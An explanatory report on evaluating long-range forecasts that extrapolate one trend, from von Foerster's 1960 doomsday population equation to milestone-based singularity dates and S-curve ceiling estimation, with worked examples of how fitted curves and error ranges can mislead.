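# Judging long-range technology forecasts that extrapolate a single trend

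## What a forecast from a single trend claims

A single-trend forecast fits one curve to one series of past values and extends the curve to predict future ones. People have used such forecasts, often decades ahead, for computer speeds, economic growth and the arrival of human-level artificial intelligence (AI). In a famous early example, *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*, predicted that the number of people on Earth would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put world population at about 8.3 billion a month beforehand. DeGeurin also noted that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates instead.

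Like every forecast of its type, the 1960 forecast has four parts: a measured series, a functional form (the type of equation assumed for the curve), the assumption that this form will persist, and an inference from the curve to an event.

The series had 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. Von Foerster and his co-authors, who worked in an electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, took them from encyclopedias, almanacs and statistical yearbooks, and threw out any that looked like copies of one another. They had an advantage over most technology forecasters because they could plot the quantity they were forecasting. Nobody can measure technological progress directly, so forecasters plot a measurable proxy, such as calculations per second per dollar, and hope that it represents progress as a whole.

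Demographers of the time would usually have picked an S-curve, which starts almost exponentially, slows and levels off at a ceiling. They had two reasons: crowding makes survival harder, and S-curves had fitted fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people, unlike fruit flies, communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might grow faster per head. An equation built on that idea runs to infinity at a finite date. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies that extrapolate technology trends, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) say that success in forecasting depends on selecting a suitable curve.

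The 1960 paper's subtitle contains the assumption of persistence, with population approaching infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Demographers call a conditional statement like this a projection. It works out what follows if present tendencies continue, whereas a forecast asserts that they will. The distinction evidently mattered to von Foerster and his two coauthors, who titled a 1962 follow-up "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies" (listed in Umpleby, *Papers on World Population*). The extrapolation failed because the trend did not persist. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

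Von Foerster may have meant the doomsday date only as a conditional. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek way of showing how hopeless a model is when it assumes that nothing changes. The paper's closing pages fit this account, since they propose a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would hold population steady at families of just over two children. But readers had some reason to take the date at face value, because the same paper says that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years".

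The forecaster still has to connect the curve to an event. A population cannot become infinite, so when an equation for it reaches infinity, somebody has to decide what that represents. Von Foerster and his co-authors decided that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death", although their equation does not describe how anyone would die. An exponential or an S-curve does not reach infinity at any date, so the forecaster must bring in a threshold from outside, such as the moment when a computer matches some estimate of the human brain's processing power, and then argue that something happens when the curve crosses it. That event may not happen even if the trend follows the curve exactly.

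### The four curves

Most forecasts of this kind use one of four functional forms. In the equations below, t is time, X(t) is the quantity at time t, and X0 is its starting value. As the quantity gets larger, percentage growth stays the same, falls or rises in the first three forms respectively, and the fourth form adds an oscillation.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, d:

X(t) = X0 × 2^(t/d)

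An exponential trend grows by the same percentage every year and never reaches infinity. It appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis.

The logistic is the standard S-curve:

X(t) = K / (1 + ((K − X0)/X0) × e^(−rt))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate the quantity would have with no ceiling, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The percentage growth rate is r × (1 − X/K), which is close to r while X is small, half of r when X reaches half the ceiling, and almost nothing near the ceiling. The curve stops accelerating at half the ceiling, its inflection point.

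Suppose two quantities start at 1. The first doubles every year, and the second grows at the same rate early on but follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

At year 5 the two curves are 3 percent apart. If measurements scattered around the true curve by 7 percent, the typical error in the 1960 population fit, an observer would struggle to tell the two apart for about six years. At year 15 they differ by a factor of 34. The logistic curve passes its inflection point just before year 10, and its ceiling is hard to estimate from the data alone until about then.

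Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that shrinks towards zero:

X(t) = C / (T − t)

C is a constant that sets the scale, and T is the critical date, when the denominator reaches zero and the equation gives infinity. The quantity doubles each time the remaining time halves. For example, 100/(100 − t) starts at 1, reaches 2 at year 50, 4 at year 75 and 8 at year 87.5, and becomes infinite at year 100. An exponential with the same values at years 0 and 50 reaches only 4 at year 100. The two curves differ by at most about 6 percent during the first 50 years.

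The 1960 population equation is almost exactly of this type. Von Foerster and his co-authors raised the time remaining to a power, which they estimated from their data as 0.990. If that power is rounded to 1, world population was roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026.

Hyperbolas come from feedback. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, sets out the general case with an equation for the growth of knowledge. In plain notation:

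rate of increase of X = g × X^n

The constant g sets the pace, and n measures how strongly the quantity feeds its own growth. When n is 1, growth is exponential. When n is above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. If X starts at 1 and initially grows by 1 percent a year (g = 0.01), setting n to 2 gives the hyperbola just described, which becomes infinite in year 100. If n is 1.1, that happens in year 1,000. After ten years, X is 1.111 when n is 2 and 1.105 when n is 1. A forecaster with ten years of ordinary data would have to use this difference of about half a percent to tell whether X will become infinite within a century or never.

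The remaining form is a power law with oscillations, and fitting it to data gives a log-periodic fit:

X(t) = A + (T − t)^z × [B + D × cos(ω × ln(T − t) + θ)]

T is again the critical date. A is a constant level, B is the size of the main trend, and z is the exponent that sets how sharply the trend bends as T approaches. If z is negative, X goes to infinity at T. If z is between 0 and 1, X stays finite but its growth rate becomes infinite at T, so the equation still breaks down there. D is the size of the oscillation, ω sets how quickly it repeats, and θ sets where in its cycle it begins. Setting A and D to zero and z to −1 gives the plain hyperbola again.

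The oscillation repeats at regular intervals in ln(T − t), the natural logarithm of the time remaining, hence the name "log-periodic". On an ordinary calendar, the swings therefore speed up. When ω is about 9, each peak is half as far from T as the one before, so peaks might come 80, 40, 20 and 10 years before the critical date. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, applied curves of this family to world population, world economic output and stock indices, and arrived at a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years. They took the idea from physics, where similar oscillations appear in models of materials about to break.

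### Two meanings of "singularity"

A mathematical singularity is a point at which an equation, or the growth rate it implies, stops having a finite value. For example, the expression 100/(100 − t) has one at t = 100. A technological singularity is a predicted break in history caused by technology, usually AI. The shared word makes it easy to switch from one meaning to the other, and writers on the future often do.

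Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. The main groupings are accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines until they far surpass human minds. Progress goes to infinity in finite time in only one of the nine, and Sandberg adds that few people, if any, think that plausible. Another identifies the singularity with the inflection point of a logistic curve, which stays finite. The mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965 in words, without a growth curve. The 1960 population paper has an equation that goes to infinity, but it does not connect this to a technological break.

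Enthusiasts can mistake an equation's critical date, when its value becomes infinite, for the date of an event, while sceptics can dismiss the equation altogether because nothing physical becomes infinite. The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen made a more careful sceptical argument. They ruled out growth equations that lead to infinite knowledge in finite time because they held that such an outcome is impossible. Sandberg's answer is that a model can be useful without holding for ever. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which mark where the theories stop applying. A growth equation may describe the present and the near future well, then fail before its critical date because of something the modeller left out.

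Johansen and Sornette make much the same defence. They call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that foreshadow a change of regime. This seems right about the equations, but it makes the forecast harder to test. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1970, some 80 years before their critical date, and then slowed. They read the slowdown as a sign that the transition had probably begun. If an explosion would have confirmed the forecast and a slowdown confirms it too, it is not obvious what would count against it. A forecaster who treats the infinity as a sign of some other event should still describe that event specifically enough that the description could turn out to be wrong.

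### Fit, accuracy and credibility

The population curve of 1960 differed from its data by about 7 percent on average over nearly two thousand years, a close fit by the standards of historical statistics. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections stayed relatively accurate until around 1993. But for mid-2024 the equation gives about 76 billion people, while the United Nations (2024) put the population that year at 8.2 billion.

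A close fit to past data shows only that a type of equation can be made to follow a particular series over a particular period. It does not show whether the series will keep following that equation, and it is no evidence about whether the trend would lead to the forecast event. Several curves may also fit almost equally well. When Johansen and Sornette tried to fit a power law directly to their series, they found many different solutions whose errors differed by a few percent at most, too little to choose between them.

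Flexible equations also fit better simply because they have more constants to adjust. The exponential and the plain hyperbola each have two, the logistic has three, and the power law with oscillations has seven. Sandberg warns that people inclined to believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to try models that produce one. A better check than closeness of fit is a hindcast, in which the analyst fits the curve only to data up to some past date and compares its forecast with what followed.

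In this report, a forecast is credible if its stated probabilities or ranges deserve to be believed, given what people could know when it was made. A credible forecast doesn't have to come true. A 70 percent chance of rain can be a good forecast for a day that stays dry, and a wild guess sometimes turns out to be right. For forecasts to be credible, ranges given an 80 percent probability should contain the outcome about eight times in ten. A single date with no range doesn't tell the reader how confident to be in it.

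The 1960 paper gave a fitted critical date of 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. Cohen pointed out to Gibbs that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. Taken literally, the range has not run out, since it extends to the middle of 2032. But the curve also implies a population for every earlier year, so the forecast can be judged before the critical date. Even with that date moved to the far end of the range and the other constants unchanged, the curve gives some 23 billion people for mid-2024.

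The 5.5-year margin of error covers only uncertainty about the critical date, assuming that growth is hyperbolic and stays so. It comes from least squares, a fitting method that finds the constants that make the squared misses as small as possible, and it leaves out the chance that the assumption is wrong. Suppose the margin stood for a two-in-three chance, the usual reading of such a figure, and a cautious reader in 1960 gave even odds that the hyperbola would last until 2026. The range then deserved a probability of about one in three. The error bars from a fitted curve leave out most of the doubt about a single-trend forecast, and an honest range has to be wide enough to include it.

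A reader can check several things to judge how wide a forecast's range should be. The proxy should represent the thing being forecast. The data should be sufficient to estimate the ceiling or the critical date precisely, and rival curves that fit the past equally well should not give very different forecasts. The stated range should be about as wide as the errors that similar extrapolations have made when forecasting the same number of years ahead. The trend should have a known cause, with some reason to expect that cause to continue. Any interim predictions that have already fallen due should have been roughly right.

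## Whether the plotted quantity stands for the thing forecast

A proxy must meet two conditions to support a forecast of an event. First, someone must set the rule for measuring it in advance, without knowing which values would fit the curve. Second, reaching a given value must imply the event, or at least make it likely. World population meets the first condition, because census-takers count people without regard to whether the totals fit a hyperbola. Lists of historical milestones have trouble with both. Computing power per dollar is easy to measure, but building an intelligent machine takes much more than reaching a given value.

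### Turning history into a data series

The milestone series that later writers reused comes from *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002). Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, had first used 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics objected that the choice might be biased. So he pooled 302 dates from thirteen lists of major events, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", a museum timeline and an encyclopedia entry. He sorted the dates into bins that were wider for earlier periods, choosing the widths so that each bin caught one cluster. He then took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical milestone". The 28 milestones run from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which share the date 1995.

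To turn a list of dates into a quantity that can grow, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is a constant divided by the number of years until the next. The complexity on his chart is therefore calculated from the dates, not measured independently.

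Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic to these values, using the milestone's number (1, 2, 3 and so on) in place of calendar time. In the exponential version, each gap is 47 percent as long as the one before: 13.4 years, then 6.3, then 3.0. All future gaps, however many there are, add up to about 25 years. Growth that is exponential in milestone number is therefore hyperbolic in calendar time, and all the change that could ever happen would have happened by 2026. Modis thought this absurd and preferred the logistic, which also fitted somewhat better and put the next three gaps at 38, 45 and 69 years.

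In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects a technological singularity in 2045, drew the opposite conclusion from the same milestones. His chart *Countdown to Singularity* plots them on log-log axes, where each equal step along either axis multiplies the value by ten. The horizontal axis shows how long ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time from that event to the next. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil took as evidence that evolution and technology have been accelerating together.

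In Moscow, the physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list without knowing of the one by Modis. It has 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, fitted a curve to each series. He turned every gap into a rate by dividing one by its length in years, then looked for the critical date that gave the best fit. For the Modis–Kurzweil series he got:

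milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year. The equation gives about one milestone a century around 1829, and one every thousand years around AD 29. For Panov's list the constant was 1.886 and the critical date 2027. Korotayev had at first raised the time remaining to a power, as in the 1960 population equation, but the fitted exponents of 1.003 and 1.01 were so close to 1 that he dropped them. Both curves therefore have the same form as the population equation and almost the same critical date.

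Korotayev concluded that a simple law has governed the pace of evolution on Earth for four billion years. He was impressed that both curves had an R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of about 0.999, which is less remarkable than it sounds because the gaps in the Modis–Kurzweil series range from 45 years to 6 billion years. With a spread that wide, a curve could miss every gap by a factor of two and still have an R² of about 0.98 on logarithmic axes.

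### Why the line comes out straight

People remember recent events in more detail than old ones. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, argues that someone living in 1600 could have listed as many earth-shattering events from the previous century as we can from the twentieth. A modern compiler reduces that list to "the Reformation" but keeps radio, flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the Internet. Compilers are also more interested in their own ancestors than in other animals. Three of the thirteen lists behind the 2002 series deal almost entirely with primates and early humans, and add 60 dates to the last 60 million years.

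The same post shows how the way someone chooses events can produce the straight line by itself. Someone listing events from billions of years ago to the present will tend to think in powers of ten, choosing something from 10 years ago, something from 100 and something from 1,000. If the events are evenly spaced on this kind of timeline, each is older than the next by the same factor, so the gap between neighbours is a fixed share of the earlier one's age. For example, if events fall 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years before the present, the gaps are 1, 2, 4 and 8 years, always half the age of the earlier event. Plotting the gaps against the events' ages on log-log axes then gives a straight line, even if nothing in the world accelerated.

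Turned into a rate, these gaps give:

milestones per year = 2 / (years before the present)

This is a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1, a constant of 2 and a critical date of today. Korotayev found exponents of 1.003 and 1.01, and constants of about 2.1 and 1.9. These numbers could result from a law of nature or from two people working on a logarithmic scale.

Modis's 2002 procedure, which merged events into bins, probably strengthened the effect. If bins widen by a roughly constant factor and each supplies one milestone, the milestones will be roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline. Modis defended the bins by saying that they followed clusters he could see in the data. Yet he noticed much the same problem in Sagan's calendar, where the choice of events seemed to follow the calendar's units of time rather than the events' own spacing.

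If the line reflects when the chart was compiled, its critical date should shift with the date of compilation. Kevin Kelly argues on his blog, The Technium, that the take-off on a log-log chart will always appear to be "just about now". The blogger Kevin Drum, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), asked why the singularity was still 40 years away when the chart seemed to show it as imminent. Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot, and that a progression needs a linear time axis. His objection is reasonable because an axis marked in powers of ten never reaches zero years before the present, but it also means that this chart can't supply a date for the singularity. Modis observed in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that the date of 2045 depends strongly on trends in computing power.

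A good test would be to collect lists compiled in 1800 or 1900 and see whether their critical dates fall near the year of compilation. Korotayev mentions one early calculation from human history, by the American historian Henry Adams in 1909. Adams got 1921 by one version and 2025 by another. Only the first date fits the vantage-point explanation, so this case doesn't settle much.

### Do independent lists agree?

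Korotayev had serious doubts about milestone lists but changed his mind because Modis and Panov had worked independently and still produced nearly identical curves. Their reference lists share no items, and 18 of Panov's 30 sources were by Russian scientists and published in Russian. Only one milestone, the origin of life, matches almost exactly in name and date across the two series.

The lists in the Modis series were not fully independent of one another. In his 2006 review of Kurzweil's book, Modis admitted that two drew heavily on the other twelve he had collected by then. One came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer without dates, so Modis added them, and the other consisted of Modis's own guesses. He also complained that Kurzweil had added the average of thirteen lists as if it were another list, and then claimed to have fifteen independent sources.

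The two final series seem to have independent sources, but both compilers worked around the year 2000 and wanted a series that ran from the distant past to their own day. If the curve described real turning points, two careful compilers should have found mostly the same ones, but they didn't. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, the Modis–Kurzweil series has ten milestones and Panov's has seven, and Korotayev calls the correlation between them "really weak". He could answer that the two men sampled the same accelerating process with different standards of importance. But the logarithmic-timeline explanation predicts that the two series would contain different events and still follow the same curve.

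A more mundane explanation for the shared critical date in the late 2020s is that, in Korotayev's equation, the time left until the critical date is 2.054 times the current gap, so each gap implies its own critical date.

| Gap in the Modis–Kurzweil series | Length in years | Critical date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Greece to the fall of Rome | 997 | 1611 |
| Fall of Rome to the Renaissance | 901 | 2411 |
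| Renaissance to the Industrial Revolution | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial Revolution to modern physics | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics to DNA and the transistor | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA and the transistor to the Internet | 45 | 2042 |

The date depends mainly on the last three gaps, and billions of years of older data have almost no effect on it. Those gaps depend on milestones at 1950 and 1995, and Modis's own list is the only one of the thirteen in the 2002 appendix with entries at those dates. In Panov's series, the final gap runs from an "information revolution" in 1950 to the end of the Communist bloc in 1991, which alone implies a critical date of about 2027. So the two series agree largely because both compilers put one milestone in 1950 and the next in the 1990s.

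A small change in which events counted as milestones would have moved the date. Modis grouped the Sputnik satellite with the transistor, nuclear energy and the Second World War in his 1950 milestone. If he had given the 1969 Moon landing its own milestone, the 45-year gap after 1950 would have become two gaps of 19 and 26 years, which imply critical dates of 1989 and 2022. Kurzweil's chart includes the personal computer but leaves out spaceflight, nuclear weapons and aeroplanes. World of Weird Things' *Ray Kurzweil's Exponential Mythology* (2009) attributes the omission to the point he wanted to prove. Whatever his reasons, he had no rule, fixed in advance, for which events to include.

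The series also does not imply any particular event. Korotayev concedes that coincidence plays a large part in the matching dates. He reads the critical date as a sign that evolution will slow down, and he thinks the slowdown has already begun. According to Korotayev, the historian Akop Nazaretyan expects a turning point more profound than the invention of agriculture. Panov applied a different method to his own list, got a critical date of 2004, and then turned to studying why technological growth was slowing.

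The straight line on a milestone chart is very weak evidence that history has accelerated, because compilers would probably have produced it even if history had not accelerated. History may still have done so. World population growth certainly sped up until about 1970, and the evidence for that comes from counts of people.

### How Modis's own forecasts fared

Modis made dated forecasts. His 2002 paper counted from 2000 and predicted the next milestone around 2013 with an exponential curve and around 2038 with a logistic one. In later papers he counted from 1995, the date of the Internet milestone, which moved these dates to 2008 and 2033. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) pointed out that the exponential implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century, and that such events were already overdue. An update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*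 (Modis, 2020), reported that the exponential had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had occurred. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2022) moved the first of these to 2009, added 2020 and 2021, and again reported that none had occurred.

The two curves gave very different dates, so in that respect the contest between them was fair. But Modis also judged what counted as a milestone. When someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, he asked whether Thomas Edison would have thought so, or people a thousand years from now. That's a reasonable answer, but it isn't a rule for choosing milestones. A supporter of the exponential curve could have nominated the smartphone for 2008 and gene editing for 2015, and nothing in the method would have excluded them.

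Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet, ten years before the date given by the logistic fit. He also rebuilt the series, which now has 14 milestones and starts with the domestication of fire. It draws on Sagan's list, Boyer's list, one that Modis made with a colleague, and 25 milestones from ChatGPT that he checked and edited, so an AI system helped compile a series in which AI is the latest milestone. The new fits put the next milestone in 2050 or 2052, depending on whether he used only the major events or all of them.

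If we accept 2023 as the date for the AI milestone, the logistic did better than the exponential. The logistic predicted a gap of 38 years after the Internet and the exponential predicted 13.4, while the actual gap was 28. But this result depends on the date chosen. Modis dates each milestone to when society began to feel its impact significantly, and people can apply that standard to AI in several ways. If we instead chose 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, the gap would be 17 years and the exponential would be more accurate.

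The peak of the logistic curve has also moved. In 2002 Modis put the fastest growth of complexity at milestone 27.89, or about 1990. In 2025 his fits put it at milestone 13.71 or 13.75 of the new series, or about 2015 by the same reckoning. The peak moved about 25 years between papers published 23 years apart, and both times it fell about a decade before publication.

He answers the objection about memory by arguing that the most important events should survive in the record, and that his forecasts depend heavily on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too recent for anyone to have forgotten one. This may well be true, but it shrinks the evidence considerably, because six milestones give only five gaps for fitting a logistic curve with three adjustable constants.

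The curve also doesn't show what the next milestone will be. In the 2022 paper, Modis suggested advances in AI, robotics and bioengineering, or a human mission to Mars, for 2033, and teleportation or the creation of life for 2078. Boyer's list ended with two future milestones, the devastation of the environment by humans and then the disappearance of humans. Modis observed that these could fit the same two dates. The forecast has very little content if such different outcomes would both confirm it.

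In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) keeps the date of about 2050 but describes the method more modestly, as a heuristic indicator and not a precise measure. The 2023 milestone is now labelled "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", which more or less includes Facebook. To test the method properly, a forecaster could name a panel in advance, give its members a definition of a milestone and a rule for dating one, and not show them the curve.

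### From cheap computing to human-level intelligence

Computing power per dollar is a much better series. Anyone can look up a machine's speed and price, and a year without progress would show on the chart. Forecasters still have some choice in what to plot. Modis noted in 2006 that Kurzweil gets curves steeper than an exponential only when he divides performance by price. In *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong suspected him of cherry-picking technologies that improved exponentially and ignoring the many that didn't. But once forecasters choose a series, they can't add or remove points to suit the curve.

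The difficulty is in getting from this series to intelligence. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a collection of AI forecasts, includes a date of 2010 that the roboticist Hans Moravec gave in 1988 and a date of 2023 that Kurzweil gave in 2001. Both men reasoned from the growth of computing power to machines that match the human brain. Their argument needs three premises:

1. Computing power per dollar will keep growing exponentially.
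2. The brain's work is equivalent to some known number of calculations per second.
3. Once hardware of that capacity is affordable, somebody will soon have software that makes it as intelligent as a person.

To arrive at a technological singularity, the forecaster must also assume that human-level machines would cause a break in history.

The curve supports the first premise, as far as past data can support any claim about the future. The second premise comes from neuroscience. Estimates of the brain's capacity are very uncertain, but this uncertainty has a limited effect on the forecast date. If the true capacity is k times the estimate, the crossing date moves by the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of k. If computing power doubles every year, an estimate that is a thousand times too low makes the forecast about ten years too early. If it doubles every two years, the forecast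 is about twenty years too early.

The curve does not support the third premise, because it contains no information about software. A payroll program run on a computer a million times faster still only does payroll. Kurzweil knew that software was a separate problem. His book has separate chapters on matching the brain's computing capacity and on the software of intelligence, and he answers "The Criticism from Software" in a later chapter. His main proposal was to reverse-engineer the brain using better and better scanning. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists the resolution of brain imaging among the many things that Kurzweil plots as exponentials. But resolution is another proxy, and relying on it requires the further premise that a sharper picture of the brain will show how the brain thinks.

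In Kurzweil's defence, cheap computing also makes software easier to find, because researchers can try more ideas and train larger models. Developers built the leading AI systems of 2026 by training neural networks on vast amounts of data, which took enormous computing power but no brain scanning. So hardware and intelligence do seem to be connected, though by a different route from the one Kurzweil emphasised. But the price curve doesn't show how long working software will take to follow affordable hardware. Moravec's forecast date of 2010 passed without human-level AI, and he could not have worked out from computing prices how much longer to wait. To estimate that, a forecaster needs a record of what AI systems can do. The task time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI model completes with a stated probability, measures this more directly, although those tasks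 may not represent real work.

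## S-curves and when their ceiling can be known

Even a well-chosen proxy cannot grow forever. A new product runs out of customers, an epidemic runs out of people to infect, and an oil field runs out of oil. This is the main argument for S-curves, and a good one. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) writes that logistic growth requires something that multiplies and a limited niche for it to fill. S-curves have also described completed growth well. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), who criticise forecasting with these curves in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, accept that they often fit past data impressively.

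But a forecaster can know that growth must stop without knowing where. The forecast depends on the ceiling, which is very hard to estimate from early data.

### How little a ceiling shows in early data

For the logistic, we can work out exactly how much difference the ceiling makes. Imagine continuing the curve's early exponential as if there were no ceiling, and call it E. To keep the algebra short, write u for ((K − X0)/X0) × e^(−rt), the term in the logistic equation that shrinks as time passes. Then:

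X = K / (1 + u) and E = K / u

Early on, u is so large that adding 1 to it makes almost no difference, which is why the two curves start out together. Dividing one by the other gives:

X / E = u / (1 + u) = 1 − 1 / (1 + u) = 1 − X/K

So the percentage by which a logistic curve falls below the exponential it followed early on is the same as the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 5 percent of the ceiling, it is 5 percent below the exponential, and at half the ceiling, it is half as high as the exponential.

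Suppose each measurement has a typical error of 10 percent. When the curve is at 5 percent of its ceiling, its shortfall from the early exponential is only half as large as the error in a single reading. More readings help less than one might hope, because the forecaster has to estimate the early exponential from the same noisy data. A fitted exponential with a slightly lower growth rate will account for much of the shortfall.

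If a quantity doubles every year early on, and someone measures it once a year for ten years with 10 percent errors, the last reading might come at 5 percent of the ceiling. The true ceiling is then 20 times the latest value, but a least-squares fit to typical data of this kind gives a 95 percent range from about three times the latest value to no ceiling at all. A little over four years later, the quantity reaches half its ceiling, so the true ceiling is twice the latest value. The ten most recent readings now rule out an exponential, but they still allow ceilings from about one and a half to three and a half times the latest value.

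Early data are much better at showing how fast something grows than where it will level off. In tests on artificial logistic data, *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found that early and middle observations gave an extremely wide confidence region when the ceiling was one of the unknowns. For the growth rate and starting size, the same observations gave a tighter region than an equal number spread over the whole curve.

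All this assumes that the growth is logistic. If it isn't, early data may contain no information about the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that grow at a constant percentage rate up to half the ceiling and only then begin to slow. Even unlimited perfect measurements below that point can't distinguish one ceiling from another. The example is artificial, but they also simulated an epidemic in a population split into groups of 10 and 90 percent. Two different sets of assumptions about immunity and incubation produced the same case numbers for 18 days, then very different ones. New technologies may spread in a similar way. The first buyers tend to be enthusiasts, and if everybody else behaves differently, sales to enthusiasts are a poor guide to the eventual size of the market.

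### How wrong fitted ceilings tend to be

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 logistic curves to artificial data and tabulated the errors by the noise in the data and the length of the historical period. Their rule of thumb is that if the data span at least half of the S-curve's range and each point is precise to better than 10 percent, the fitted ceiling should be within 20 percent of the true ceiling, with 90 percent confidence. In 2007 Modis gave a confidence of 95 percent for much the same conditions.

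For a series of only ten yearly readings, the calculation above gives a wider range than this rule does. The rule is also circular, because a forecaster who uses it must know what share of the curve the data cover, and that depends on the ceiling. Someone who underestimates the ceiling will overestimate that share and expect too small an error. Sandberg and colleagues raise a similar objection to a rule from the early months of COVID-19 that forecasts become reliable once cases pass a third of the ceiling. The paper that proposed that rule had badly underestimated the ceilings.

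Early fits often underestimate the ceiling. According to Sandberg and colleagues, they tend to put it at about twice the current level and the inflection point close to the present. One of their examples is a July 2020 paper that fitted a logistic model to the pandemic and predicted a peak in late October, with 14.12 million total infections. By September 2021 the actual total was at least ten times as high.

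Modis, who estimates that he has fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves to historical data, reports the same bias. He compensates by fitting each series several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling, "within reason". Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error. That is fair, but one forecast near the edge of its error range is weak support for the method.

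Marketing researchers have studied this problem using the Bass model, an S-curve for sales of new products. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, refitted the model to twelve innovations as later observations came in. Each 10 percent rise in the observed number of adopters went with a rise of roughly 5 percent in the estimated ceiling. They found about the same upward drift in simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly, so a wrong choice of curve can't be the whole explanation. In conditions typical of marketing, the fitted ceiling could be 20 percent too low. When they fitted a more flexible model to six innovations, the estimates drifted more.

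Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis on energy forecasting, also finds the bias early in the curve. He reports that it can persist when 30 percent of the curve is already visible, and that the ceiling estimates also vary widely. Fits get the growth rate and the noise about right, so he uses those to simulate series, measures how far the fitted ceilings miss in the simulations, and adjusts the real estimate accordingly.

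The bias may not always be in the same direction. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, a follow-up to the 1997 study, found opposite patterns in the Bass estimates depending on how lopsided the true curve was. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth starts to slow sharply while the quantity is still small. That seems sensible, but a lower bound is much less informative than the estimates most S-curve forecasts give.

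### Three S-curves and three ceilings

A forecaster who has settled on an S-curve still has to choose which one. Besides the logistic, two common choices are the Gompertz curve and the Bass curve. The Gompertz equation is:

X(t) = K × e^(−a × e^(−bt))

Here K is again the ceiling, a fixes the starting point and b sets the pace. Percentage growth slows from the start, so a Gompertz curve has no exponential phase. The Bass model assumes that some people buy a product spontaneously and others because they see it in use. Its constant p measures spontaneous buying and q measures imitation. When p is zero, the model reduces to the logistic.

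The choice of curve can matter a great deal. Suppose a quantity is growing at 45 percent a year when it stands at 10, and at 30 percent a year when it stands at 100. Each curve can match both growth rates exactly. The Bass curve has an extra constant, so the example also assumes spontaneous buying starts at one unit a year.

| Curve | Percentage growth rate at level X | Ceiling that matches both figures |
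|---|---|---|
| Logistic | r × (1 − X/K) | 280 |
| Bass | (p × K/X + q) × (1 − X/K) | about 540 |
| Gompertz | b × ln(K/X) | 10,000 |

In the logistic model, the whole slowdown comes from the approaching ceiling. In the Bass model, part of it occurs because spontaneous buying adds a lot to percentage growth while sales are small and very little later. On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate falls by the same number of percentage points each time the quantity multiplies by ten, so if it falls from 45% to 30% over one tenfold increase, growth will stop after two more.

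More data between the two points would help in principle. When the quantity is 50, the logistic implies growth of about 38 percent and the other two about 34 or 35 percent. But if each yearly reading has a 10 percent error, the growth between two readings has an error of roughly 14 percentage points.

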